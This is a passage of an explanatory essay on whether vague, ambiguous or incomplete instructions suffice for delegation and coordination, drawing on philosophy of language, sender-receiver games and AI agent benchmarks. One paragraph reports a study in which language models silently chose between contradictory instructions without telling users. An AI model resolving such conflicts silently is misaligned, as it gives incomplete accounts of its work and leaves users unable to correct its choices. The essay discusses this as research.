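# Whether underspecified natural language is enough for coordination and delegation

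## What does it mean for underspecified language to suffice?

Natural language is the language people ordinarily speak and write, unlike formal notations such as computer code. People use it to delegate tasks and coordinate with each other, and now also to instruct AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step work. Much of what people say is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the hearer must settle in order to act. Philosophers, linguists, economists and computer scientists have all studied how much this matters, but they use different terms and different standards for what is good enough.

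Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "Tidy up the report before Friday." The goal is unclear, since the manager might want the assistant to correct the spelling, make the headings match or rewrite the muddled chapter on costs. The scope is also unclear, because the manager doesn't say whether the appendices count. The manager sets no limits either, so the assistant doesn't know whether it's acceptable to cut paragraphs or change a number that looks wrong. The manager also assumes the assistant knows background facts such as which report it is, where the latest version is and who will read it.

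People who test AI agents sort the gaps in much the same way. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Scale AI, distinguishes gaps in the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. For example, "Write the summary" leaves out the audience and length, and "Book a reasonable flight" leaves out the budget.

### Vague, ambiguous, missing, contradictory

"Tidy" is vague because no sharp boundary separates a tidy report from an untidy one, but a vague word can still carry information. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, compares hearing that someone is "taller than 173 cm" with hearing that they are "tall". The first rules out every height below 173 cm, while the second rules out none but makes greater heights more probable. In the same way, "tidy up" makes proofreading likely and a new round of interviews unlikely, without setting a boundary between them.

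An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct readings. If the manager adds "and check the figures", the assistant may check the numbers or the charts. Égré treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity whose readings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes the two notions and treats borderline cases as the mark of vagueness. The distance between the readings probably matters most to someone carrying out an instruction. An assistant who tidies to a slightly wrong standard has nearly done the job, while one who checks the charts when the manager meant the numbers has done a different job.

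Content can also be missing, meaning that the words don't address some detail. The encyclopedia's example is a speaker with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear but doesn't specify which sister. Often the situation supplies the missing detail. "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should come cooked or raw, but a diner will complain about raw steak and a butcher's customer will not. Sometimes the detail doesn't matter. A commenter in the forum thread *The value of ambiguous speech* observed that any library will do for the errand "Go to the library and get me Moby-Dick". The troublesome omissions are the ones the hearer can't detect. Pu and colleagues give the request "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the age range, the request is still complete and sensible but describes a different task, so the hearer has no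 cue to ask for clarification.

No hearer can follow contradictory instructions all at once. Suppose a manager wants a fourteen-page report brought under ten pages with nothing cut. If reformatting doesn't save enough space, the assistant has to decide which demand to drop, and the manager may never learn that there was a decision. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) measured how often language models disclosed the conflict when given two incompatible instructions of equal authority. The models acknowledged it in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both instructions could be satisfied. While doing an ordinary task, they pointed it out in only 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and simply answered in 42%. *ConInstruct* (2025) also distinguishes detecting a conflict from telling the user about it.

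Authors define "underspecification" differently. Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information, and the encyclopedia also distinguishes it from ambiguity and vagueness. The broad sense, which covers missing, vague and ambiguous content, suits questions about action better because the assistant must resolve all three before the work can go ahead.

### Handing over a task and acting together

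The manager's message delegates a task, leaving some choices to the assistant. The right choices are the ones the manager wanted, however the assistant interprets the message. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to testing AI agents. It blurs or removes part of a task but still scores the agent against the original, including restrictions the agent never saw. The agent can look for the information, ask, or proceed on a guess. *AM-Bench* also scores finishing the task separately from keeping within its limits, which seems right, because an assistant can deliver a tidy report after opening a confidential folder.

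When two assistants receive the same message, they must also coordinate, because their actions have to fit together. Both might rewrite the chapter on costs, so that one overwrites the other's work, or each might assume the other is doing it, so that nobody does. The economist Thomas Schelling described a pure case of coordination, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and each must guess where the other will look. Any floor will do as long as they both choose it.

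Underspecified language can therefore be enough for coordination but not for delegation, or the reverse. Two assistants who misread the manager in the same way will work together smoothly but produce the wrong report. A report may also end up with two heading styles because each assistant picked a different one, even if the manager would have accepted either.

### How much understanding is shared

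People can use the same word without agreeing on exactly where it applies. In *Coordination through ambiguous language*, Crescenzi (2022) imagines Ann and Bob, who agree to call off a walk if the temperature is "extreme". For Ann, that means −5 °C or below, or 30 °C or above. For Bob, it means 0 °C or below, or 35 °C or above. At −10 °C both stay at home, and at 15 °C both turn up. At 32 °C only Ann considers the temperature extreme, so Bob waits alone. Crescenzi's other example is a central banker who promises to hold interest rates if growth is "sustained". Every firm hears the same speech, but each applies its own threshold without knowing the others'.

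Shared understanding means that agents interpret words the same way for the matter at hand. On a mild day, Ann and Bob have all the shared understanding they need, even if they would describe 32 °C differently.

Ann and Bob might fail to coordinate their walk even if their cut-offs are identical. If Ann suspects that Bob is hardier, she may set out at 32 °C after all so as not to leave him standing there, and end up waiting for him. This can happen because she doesn't know that they agree. Bob might know that they agree and still wonder whether Ann knows it. Each such doubt is a reason to hesitate, and the doubts can accumulate.

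A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that the others know it, and so on. Whether real speakers ever fully reach common knowledge is disputed.

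Ann and Bob may also be wrong about whether they agree on what a sentence means. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, construct a logic in which the truth of a sentence depends on who is interpreting it. In one version, the hearers of a public announcement never consider that anyone could interpret it differently, so each believes that her own reading is common knowledge even though the readings differ. To them, this would feel exactly like real agreement, so they would have no reason to ask what the others understood. Sometimes only one side is unaware of the ambiguity, as when a politician knows that different groups of voters will interpret a statement differently but the voters do not.

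### A game with two states and two messages

Economists and philosophers use sender-receiver games to say what a message is worth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes the simplest form, in which a sender who has information sends a message to a receiver who lacks it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't directly affect either player's payoff. The philosopher David Lewis introduced such games in his study of convention, using the example of a sexton who hangs lanterns in a church tower to tell Paul Revere whether the British are coming by land or by sea.

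*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a version with two states. A company called Rayco wants to hire Sally, whose ability is high or low with equal probability. Only she knows which. She tells Rayco either "my ability is high" or "my ability is low", and Rayco then gives her a demanding or an undemanding job. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
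|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally says nothing, Rayco does best by giving her the undemanding job, which yields it a payoff of 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average. If she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, she always gets the right job and Rayco averages 2. Her own average rises from 0.5 to 1.5. She has no reason to lie, because she also does worse in the wrong job.

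Sally could use any words Rayco understood, such as "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low. There is also always an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither player can improve on by changing alone) in which Rayco ignores whatever she says, so she has no reason to be informative. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for two parties who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. It is still a useful baseline because it shows how well they would do without communicating.

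If the demanding job paid better, so that a low-ability Sally got 2 from it instead of 0 and the other payoffs stayed the same, she would claim high ability whether or not it was true. Rayco would expect this, and its average payoff would fall back to 1.5. The sentence "my ability is high" would be as clear as before, but Rayco would no longer have a reason to believe it, and better wording would not give it one.

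When the conflict is milder, coarse messages can still be credible, a case the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she always wants Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. An exact figure is not credible, because she would inflate it, but she can credibly say whether her ability is below or above 0.3. Rayco will take the lower message to mean 0.15 on average and the upper one to mean 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants Rayco to believe it is 0.4, which is midway between those averages. She therefore prefers to send the lower message when her ability is below 0.3 and the upper one when it is above. In the standard version of the model, where losses grow with the square of the error, this bias of 0.1 rules out dividing abilities into three or more groups. As the bias grows,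 her messages become less informative, until they convey nothing.

### Three standards

Whether underspecified language suffices depends on what it is compared with. It may only have to leave the parties better off than they would be with no message. It may have to work as well as a precise language, so that the same parties, with the same interests, would gain nothing if every expression had one fixed meaning. Or it may have to be reliable enough to act on without further checks, which holds when the expected loss from misreading it is no greater than the burden of checking.

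Suppose again that Sally has no reason to lie, but that she speaks loosely, saying "I've done a fair bit of this" or "I'm fairly new to it". Rayco understands her correctly eight times out of ten, whatever her ability. The company could also run a trial day, which costs it 0.2 and reveals her ability for certain.

| What Rayco does | Its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Hears nothing, gives the undemanding job | 1.5 |
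| Acts on Sally's loose words | 1.6 |
| Runs the trial day first | 1.8 |
| Acts on words that it never misreads | 2.0 |

Rayco does better by following her words than it would if she said nothing, but it still should not act on them alone. Running the trial would bring it 1.8 whether or not she spoke, so her words add nothing if Rayco is going to check anyway. In this game, following her words is better than ignoring them only if Rayco understands her correctly more than 75% of the time. At 70%, following them would bring it 1.4, which is less than it would get by ignoring them.

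If the trial had cost 0.5, Rayco would have been right to skip it and trust the same words. Reliability in this sense depends on both the words and the stakes. Pu and colleagues argue that an AI agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the interruption, the delay and the user's waning confidence in an agent that asks too much. The manager loses five minutes if the assistant misreads "tidy up" and leaves the headings inconsistent, but far more if it throws away the only copy of an appendix.

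Pu and colleagues also test whether a gap matters. They remove a piece of an instruction, run agents several times on what remains, and compare the results. They call the gap benign if every run reaches the same successful result, divergent if some runs succeed but the results vary, and outcome-critical if every run fails because the piece is missing. Rayco's position at 80% is roughly a divergent gap. The classification depends on the number of runs, because a few runs can't distinguish an agent that guesses well by chance from one that reliably fills the gap.

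The standards cannot be ranked from weakest to strictest. When Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her loose words are no better than silence, but they are as good as a precise language, which would not help Rayco either. If she is honest and Rayco understands her 95% of the time, acting on her words brings 1.9, which is more than the trial day would bring but less than a precise language would.

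Language models show a similar split. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that, by default, models met 41.1% of the requirements that prompts left out. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to do worse after a change of model or wording, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%, so relying on them unchecked is risky. Spelling out every requirement did not consistently help either, because models have a limited ability to follow instructions and requirements can conflict. A fair test of the manager's one-line note would therefore compare its results with those of the longer brief, including any mistakes the assistant would make in reading and following that brief.

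## Must people mean the same thing by their words?

Crescenzi's walkers missed each other at 32 °C because they drew the boundary of "extreme" at different temperatures. This might suggest that people can rely on words only when they mean the same thing by them. The logician Gottlob Frege came close to this view in an 1896 letter, which *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane, 2020) takes as its starting point. Frege wrote that everyday language has done its job when people connect "the same thought, or approximately the same thought, with the same sentence".

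MacFarlane calls the picture behind this remark the Simple Model of Communication. On this model, communication succeeds exactly when the hearer grasps the truth condition the speaker intended, meaning how the world must be for her statement to be true. The argument for it is that a speaker who knows something the hearer doesn't chooses a sentence that is true if that thing is so. If he works out what would make the sentence true, and trusts her, he now knows it too. If he arrives at a different truth condition, he comes to believe something she didn't tell him, and it may be false. *Underspecification and Communication* (2024) describes the usual version, in which people assert propositions and the audience identifies them from its knowledge of the words and the situation.

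Some failures fit the model well. MacFarlane imagines a chemist who tells her assistant "I want you to clean this test tube" without pointing at one. The assistant can't tell which tube she means, so she has failed to communicate. He may still guess the right tube, or wash the whole rack to be safe, and either way she gets her clean tube. MacFarlane distinguishes successful communication from getting the tube cleaned, and only communication counts for his purposes. Someone handing over a task will mostly care about getting it done, which may need much less agreement.

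### Ann's blue book

Parikh (1994), in *Vagueness and utility*, argued for this with a story about another Ann and Bob, and Parikh (2021), in *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein’s Language Games*, gives the figures. Ann, who teaches mathematics, phones Bob, who teaches history at the same college, and asks him to bring in her topology book for a class at two. He asks what it looks like, and she says it is blue. Ann owns 1,000 books, and neither of them knows that they apply "blue" differently.

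| | Blue to Bob | Not blue to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue to Ann | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Not blue to Ann | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If Ann had said nothing about the colour, Bob would have looked at about 500 books on average before finding the right one. As it is, he starts with the 300 that he considers blue. The topology book is one of Ann's 250 blue books, and Bob agrees about 225 of those, so there is a 90% chance that it is in his pile. In that case he finds it after 150 books on average. Otherwise he goes through all 300 for nothing and then, on average, half of the other 700, which makes 650. His expected search is

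0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 650 = 200 books.

Ann has saved Bob 300 books, although they disagree about the colour of 100. Parikh concludes that she helped him without conveying a proposition, since they share no meaning of "blue" that could determine one.

If Bob had drawn the boundary exactly where Ann does, he would have searched a pile of 250 books and checked 125 on average. The mismatch adds 75 books to his average search, so Ann's word saves him 300 books compared with her saying nothing, instead of the 375 it would have saved if they had both used it in the same way.

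The same arithmetic shows that Ann and Bob need little agreement about which books are blue, so Frege's "approximately the same thought" is a very weak requirement here. Suppose the book is in Bob's blue pile with probability *p*. His average search is then 150*p* + 650(1 − *p*), or 650 − 500*p*, which is below 500 whenever *p* is above 0.3. Bob's blue books make up 30% of the collection, so the hint helps as long as a book that Ann calls blue is more likely than a random book to be one that Bob calls blue. That would be true even if they agreed on only 76 of her 250.

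The hint shortens Bob's search on average, but as van Deemter points out in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, it leaves him worse off than no hint if the book is one of the 25 that only Ann considers blue. He then looks at 650 books instead of 500. If Bob has time to check only 300 books before Ann's class at two, the hint raises his chance of finding the right one from 30% to 90%, but she still teaches without it one time in ten.

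Bob also has an advantage that many people carrying out instructions lack. He can recognize the topology book by the title on its cover, so he only needs "blue" to decide where to look first. If Ann had instead asked him to throw out all her blue books, he would have thrown out 75 that she wanted to keep and kept 25 that she wanted gone, without any sign that something was wrong. Their meanings of "blue" overlap equally in both errands, but only in the first can Bob recover from the mismatch.

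Bob could shorten his search further by treating his own boundary for "blue" less strictly. Van Deemter quotes Parikh's 1994 remark that Bob probably also has a wider category of "bluish" books, and will turn to those once the blue ones run out. Suppose there are 400 bluish books, including every book that either Bob or the speaker would call blue. The unlucky search then falls from 650 books to 350, and the average from 200 to 170. Van Deemter also suggests that Bob could rank the books by how blue they look and start with the bluest. But a hearer has a reason to do this only if he realises that other people may use the word differently.

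Parikh doesn't claim to have a general theory. He mentions a report that one country is "massing troops" on another's border, which governments and generals will interpret differently. He thinks their reactions are still partly predictable, but nobody has explained how.

### Understanding without one exact message

A defender of the Simple Model could accept every number in Parikh's story and still say that Ann failed to communicate. Bob found the book, but the assistant who washed the whole rack also produced a clean tube. MacFarlane's argument against the model is harder to dismiss because it uses remarks that hearers seem to understand perfectly well.

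If the chemist's test tubes range in height from 25 cm down to 10 cm and she says "The tall test tube contains hydrofluoric acid", her assistant can work out that she means the tallest, because the phrase fits only if a single tube counts as tall. He doesn't need to know where she draws the line. But if she says "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid", she rules out the acid being only in the 22 cm tubes if she counts only tubes of 24 cm and above as tall, but not if she counts 21 cm as tall. The assistant can't tell which she means, and she has probably never decided. He still understands her, though he wouldn't if she had said "some of the snurg test tubes".

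One way to save the model is to say that "tall" has an exact boundary, fixed by how the whole community uses the word, even though nobody knows where it lies. The chemist and her assistant would then mean the same thing by using the public word. MacFarlane replies that "tall" is too flexible for this to work. Someone who calls a group of third-graders tall may be comparing them with their class, their school or their city. A film director who wants "something tall" on the left of a shot may want an object of 14 to 16 feet. The community's usage limits how a speaker can use the word, but the hearer still has to work out which of the permitted uses this is.

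Another defence uses an idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The assistant could understand the chemist to be saying that there is acid in some of the tubes above *whatever threshold applies here*. Both of them could grasp that single message without knowing the threshold. But MacFarlane doubts that people ordinarily suppose there is such a threshold. The same reasoning would also make "clean this test tube" a perfectly good request to clean whichever tube "this" refers to, even if the assistant couldn't tell which tube that was.

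The philosopher Jeffrey King calls cases like the second remark about acid *felicitous underspecification*. King (2024) explains in *Précis of felicitous underspecification* that many expressions need the situation to complete their meaning. Sometimes the situation doesn't determine a single completion, yet nobody finds anything wrong with the remark. In his main example, which really happened, he was surfing with a friend, Glenn, and noticed that some surfers in a loose group to the south were getting incredible rides. He said, "Those guys are good," with no exact group in mind, and Glenn accepted the remark. By contrast, "He is smart" is defective if someone says it out of the blue, when nobody has mentioned a man and the speaker has none in mind.

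King thinks such a remark has a range of candidate meanings. Suppose one candidate group includes Zeke but not Sid, another includes Sid but not Zeke, and both include the other four surfers. Glenn then has to decide what to believe. According to *Felicitous Underspecification*, Buchanan's (2024) review of King's book, King proposes that the hearer should accept the weakest combination of candidates that answers the question under discussion as well as any stronger one would. If the friends are wondering whether anyone good is out today, Glenn only needs to accept that one group or the other is good. If they are wondering which surfers are good, he gets a fuller answer by accepting both candidates, and so believes that Zeke and Sid are both good. In other cases the choice makes no difference. For example, "Sophie's skis" could mean the skis she owns, made or is using, but it doesn't matter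 which if they are all the same pair.

This account still requires people to share quite a lot. The speaker must intend a particular range of candidate meanings, and an attentive hearer who knows what the two of them take for granted must be able to recognise that range. Parikh's Ann and Bob don't meet this condition, since neither knows that "blue" has a second candidate meaning. When a couple planning a wedding say "Let's go with a local firm", another of King's examples, they may be leaving open whether the firm should be local to the town, the county or a wider area. A planner can then choose freely among the three. But if one of the couple wanted the money to stay in the town, the range was narrower than the planner thought, and choosing a firm from across the county would be a mistake.

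Buchanan's main objection concerns the combined message. He thinks speakers leave the group of surfers open because they can't reasonably intend any exact group, knowing that the hearer could never pick it out. If there are fifteen candidates, the hearer seems no better able to pick out the combination of all fifteen than a combination of the first twelve. King's combined message therefore looks like one more candidate that the speaker never had in mind. King could answer that people have absorbed his rule and expect one another to follow it. Buchanan says King is sympathetic to this idea, although the book doesn't argue for it. This is an empirical claim, and testing it would mean finding out what hearers like Glenn come to believe about Zeke and Sid.

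Speaks (2024), in *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, questions whether the phenomenon exists at all. Roberts (2024), in *Anaphora resolution vs. supplementation*, doubts that it is as common as King thinks. She argues that most of King's successful examples aren't underspecified because they are anaphora, in which an expression gets its meaning from something already available in the conversation, as a pronoun does. That might well be true of "those guys", said while both friends are watching the same surfers. It is harder to see what in the chemist and her assistant's conversation could settle where "tall" begins.

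### Working out a speaker as she talks

King lets the situation complete the meaning of a word, but he assumes that the word brings some stable meaning to it. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that hearers could manage with less. His 1986 essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who uses the phrase to mean "a nice arrangement of epithets". The audience understands her, although no dictionary gives her words that meaning.

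Davidson explained this with two kinds of theory. A hearer comes to a conversation with a *prior theory*, his expectations about what this speaker's words will mean. When she says something that doesn't fit, he adjusts it and arrives at a *passing theory*, which is how he interprets her on this occasion. The speaker's prior theory is her expectations about how the hearer is prepared to interpret her, and her passing theory is the interpretation she intends him to reach. Communication succeeds when the two passing theories coincide, even if the prior theories differ. The passing theory may be no use for the next speaker or even the next sentence.

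Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a body of shared rules that people learn in advance and then apply. This put him in disagreement with accounts such as Lewis's, which treat a language as a convention. But he still required the speaker and hearer to end up with the same interpretation, even if they don't agree on it until the moment of speaking.

Michael Dummett, the essay's most prominent critic, replied that this kind of repair depends on the shared language that Davidson wanted to do without. A hearer gets from "epitaphs" to "epithets" because he knows what both words ordinarily mean and can see that the first makes no sense here. Mrs Malaprop also takes herself to be speaking ordinary English, and would presumably admit her mistake if someone showed her a dictionary. MacFarlane recalls a similar observation by Tyler Burge. If a woman says that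 she has arthritis in her thigh and then learns that arthritis is a disease of the joints, she will say that she must have been wrong, not that she was using the word in her own way. People defer to the common meaning of a word, which is hard to explain if only passing theories matter.

Dummett seems to be right that hearers start from the common meaning of a speaker's words. Davidson could still be right that the common meaning often isn't enough to understand the speaker. How much the hearer still has to work out depends on how much people's meanings differ to begin with.

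### How far do meanings differ?

Parikh invented the overlap of 225 books out of 250, but he also ran a small test in Sicily. He asked people how true it was that a handkerchief is an item of clothing, or that Sonia Gandhi, who was born in Italy and became an Indian citizen, is an Indian. They gave very different answers. He took this as a problem for fuzzy logic, which assigns statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, because people didn't agree on the degrees either.

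Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Shades of confusion*, measured such differences more systematically, using colours. They showed people in the United States a word and asked them to click on the colour they most associated with it, out of 88. There were 200 words, half concrete and half abstract, and each person saw 40. The data came from 485 participants who passed attention and colour-vision checks. People mostly agreed about words such as "lemon" but chose widely different colours for words such as "fairness". More abstract words generally had more variable colours.

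Everyone then went through the same 40 words again. The words on which people disagreed most with each other were also the words on which they disagreed most with themselves, with a correlation of 0.81. If each person had one fixed colour in mind for every word and only clicked a little inaccurately, their two answers should have been about as far apart for "lemon" as for "fairness". Individuals seem instead to associate a range of colours with each word, which is wide for some words and narrow for others. A person's own two answers were still closer together than the answers of two different people, so the range isn't the same for everyone.

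During the second round, participants also said how strongly they expected others to share their choice. Their expectations closely matched actual agreement, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that people know which words others may understand differently. A speaker who knows this could add detail when she says "fairness" but not when she says "lemon".

Other research is less encouraging. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people how similar various animals and politicians were to one another and which features they had. They grouped people who answered alike and estimated that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty distinct versions of its meaning in the population. Participants were mostly unaware of this and greatly overestimated how many others shared their version.

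The two findings can both be true. A correlation shows that people expect more agreement about "lemon" than about "fairness", but it would be just as high if they overestimated agreement on every word by the same amount. Murthy and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the log odds of agreement, which tests whether the two rise and fall together but not whether people estimate the level of agreement correctly. People may be good at ranking words by their risk of misunderstanding while underestimating that risk for all of them, in which case they would ask for clarification about the right words but not often enough.

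Neither study measures quite what Ann and Bob disagree about. Two people can associate fairness with different colours and still agree on which decisions are fair. People who disagree about how much a penguin resembles a whale will usually point to the same bird when someone asks for the penguin. So even if people hold thirty versions of a concept, this could lead to very few failed errands. Bob needs to know how often he and Ann would sort the same books differently, which depends on the books on the shelf as well as on their concepts.

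Murthy and colleagues also tested what happens when people have to act on their differing associations. They had 107 pairs of people play a guessing game. Both players saw the same four words, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The speaker could send only a colour, and the listener had to guess the word from it, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. Both players then learned whether the guess was right, and they swapped roles between rounds.

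| Words in the game | Correct in round 1 | Correct in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared colours | about 67% | about 91% |
| Variable colours | about 54% | about 78% |

These results give some support to both Davidson and Dummett. Even with the variable words, strangers did twice as well as chance on the first round, so they must have started with something in common. They then improved by adapting to each other. After the game, partners' associations had moved closer together for the words they had played with, but hardly at all for words that hadn't come up. Whoever spoke first had more influence, since the second speaker ended up nearer to the first speaker's original association than to their own.

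However, both kinds of words gained about 24 percentage points, so adapting didn't narrow the gap between them. The players also found out after every guess whether they had understood each other, and that feedback is often missing when someone hands over a task. In Parikh's example, Bob gets only one try, while Ann is at lunch.

### Could it help to mean different things?

Everything so far treats differences in meaning as a drawback that people can often tolerate. Kabbach and Herbelot (2022), in *Language without shared meaning*, argue that the differences are an advantage. They start from the fact that nobody can inspect another person's mind. Speakers can observe only open disagreement, and its absence doesn't show that their concepts match. Two people can agree that kittens are cute while disagreeing about when a kitten becomes a cat and what makes anything cute. If one of them called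 the animal in front of them a dog, they would need to settle how to use the word, but each could follow the agreed usage with a different private concept.

They also object to Frege's solution, which requires people to have only approximately the same thought. They argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to say what makes two meanings similar and how similar is enough. This is a fair general objection, but for a particular task the question can have an exact answer. For example, Bob's search gets shorter if the chance that he calls Ann's book blue is above 30%.

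Kabbach and Herbelot then offer an evolutionary hypothesis. A group whose members think differently from one another is more likely to include someone who comes up with a useful new idea when circumstances change. Because people can coordinate on the use of words without aligning their concepts, the idea can then spread through the group without eliminating the differences that produced it.

The paper contains no simulation of this, and its evidence covers only parts of the argument. Some of that evidence comes from an earlier study by Kabbach and Herbelot, which used computer models of word meaning. Aligning two models on part of their vocabulary didn't necessarily make them more similar overall. The models often improved their surface agreement by using features peculiar to each of them. This supports the claim that people could agree in their use of words while their concepts stay different,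 though Kabbach and Herbelot say it shows only that this is possible. It also doesn't show that a group gains anything from the difference.

To argue that differences in meaning are useful, Kabbach and Herbelot cite a model of toolmaking by Toya and Hashimoto (2018), in which certain ways of nesting one operation inside another led to more tools, more varied tools and better survival. Several different nested structures can produce the same sequence of steps, and this variety can be useful. But the variety is in how the toolmakers combine their actions, and the result doesn't require them to mean different things by their words. People who use "sharp" in the same way can still invent different methods of sharpening a stone. Kabbach and Herbelot acknowledge that the model does little to explain how an innovation would spread, which is the part of their hypothesis that depends most on language.

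To test the hypothesis properly, one could simulate two groups that use the same words, one with matching concepts and one with differing concepts, and then change their environment. The simulation would have to record how often each group finds a solution and how well the solution spreads. It would also have to count the losses from misreading, such as Bob's 650 books or the 75 he should have kept, because omitting them could make the group with differing concepts appear more successful than it was.

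## Must speakers know that they share a language?

Ann's hint about the blue book saved Bob time even though they applied "blue" differently. Conversely, two people may use their words in exactly the same way and still fail to act together, because one of them doubts that their usage matches or suspects that the other doubts it. The philosopher David Lewis took such doubts seriously, and his account of what a language is excludes them.

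In *Convention* (1969), Lewis treated a language as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though another would have served just as well. In his example of the sexton's signal to Paul Revere, one lantern could mean that the British were coming by land and two by sea, or the reverse. The sexton hangs one for land because he expects Revere to read it that way, and Revere reads it that way because he expects the sexton to use it that way. Each man's expectation depends on what he thinks the other expects, so Lewis required the regularity to be common knowledge.

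*Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) recalls a puzzle from Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. Referring to a woman as "she" or "Nancy" seems to require common knowledge of who she is, meaning that speaker and listener each know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Clark and Marshall thought that this endless list of conditions looked absurdly complicated for something people do all day. Either common knowledge is easier to get than it seems, or people can refer to someone without it.

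### Two generals and a hundred emails

The coordinated-attack problem suggests that speakers can't know that they share a language. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a city, which they can take only if both attack. They communicate by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but she won't attack unless she knows that her message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but he won't attack unless he knows that it arrived, so she has to confirm the confirmation.

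If the generals refuse to run any risk of attacking alone, no number of messages is enough to get them to attack. Suppose there were a shortest exchange after which both attack. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even without it, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. But then the last message is unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

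Real people accept small risks. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein allowed for this in what became known as the email game, and the generals still stayed in camp. Suppose conditions are good half the time, and only the first general can see whether they are. A joint attack in good conditions is worth 2 to each general. A general who attacks alone, or in bad conditions, loses 3, and one who stays in camp gets 0. When conditions are good, the first general's computer automatically emails the second general's, which automatically replies, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 on average.

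If the second general has received nothing, he can be 99% sure that conditions are bad, so he stays in camp. Now suppose the first general sees good conditions but gets no reply. Either her email got lost, which had a 1% chance, or the reply did, which had a 0.99% chance. It is therefore slightly more likely than not (50.25%) that he received nothing and will stay in camp. The best she can expect from attacking is

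0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 = −0.51,

so she stays too. If the second general has received one email but no answer to his reply, he reasons in the same way, because it is slightly more likely than not that his reply got lost and that she is staying. The argument repeats at every step. After ninety emails, both generals know that conditions are good and know a great deal about each other's knowledge, but neither attacks. Had they been able to commit themselves in advance to attacking whenever the first email got through, they would have succeeded in 99% of the good cases.

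Uncertain timing can also prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) describes a general who learns at about noon whether conditions will be good at sundown. She sends the news to another general by an emissary who always gets through but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. After two hours she knows that he has the message. But he may have only just received it, and he can't rule out that the journey took one hour, in which case she couldn't yet be sure it had arrived. So she doesn't know that he knows that she knows. That takes another hour, as does each level after it, so common knowledge in the usual sense doesn't arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. By this definition, even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands lack common knowledge of their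 deal, because their brains take slightly different and uncertain times to register it.

The generals can nevertheless attack successfully. The first prepares when she sends the emissary, and the second prepares when the emissary arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a looser definition of common knowledge that fits this case. It requires the first general to know, when she sends the emissary, that the second will know, when the emissary arrives, that she knew, and so on. They don't have to know these things at the same moment, as long as the sending never happens without the arrival, or the arrival without the sending. This makes Clark and Marshall's puzzle less worrying, since two people at the same café table can have common knowledge that they have met. It doesn't help the generals in the email game, because their messages may never arrive.

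### When a speaker may lack the word

The generals understand every message that reaches them. They are unsure about the conditions and about whether messages arrive, whereas Lewis was concerned with doubts about the language itself. *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2013) models such doubts by making each person's vocabulary private information. A speaker may lack some words, and a hearer may be unable to tell some words apart. One of its motivating examples is a white paper on American power lines, whose writers complained that people discussing who should pay for new lines used words such as "benefits" in radically different ways.

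Suppose Sally's ability is again equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, but she and Rayco now both want her job's difficulty to match her ability. Both lose the square of any mismatch. If she says nothing, Rayco gives her a job of difficulty 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. If they share two words, such as "competent" for the lower half of the range and "proficient" for the upper half, Rayco can offer jobs of difficulty 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, and the expected loss falls to 1/48, or 0.0208.

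Now suppose that everyone knows "competent" but only some applicants know "proficient". When Sally says that she is competent, Rayco can't tell whether she chose the word or had no other. In the working-paper version of Blume and Board's *Language Barriers* (2009), which contains this example without the job applicants, a sender who knows both words uses the higher one only above a threshold of

(4*p* − 3 + √(9 − 8*p*)) / 4*p*,

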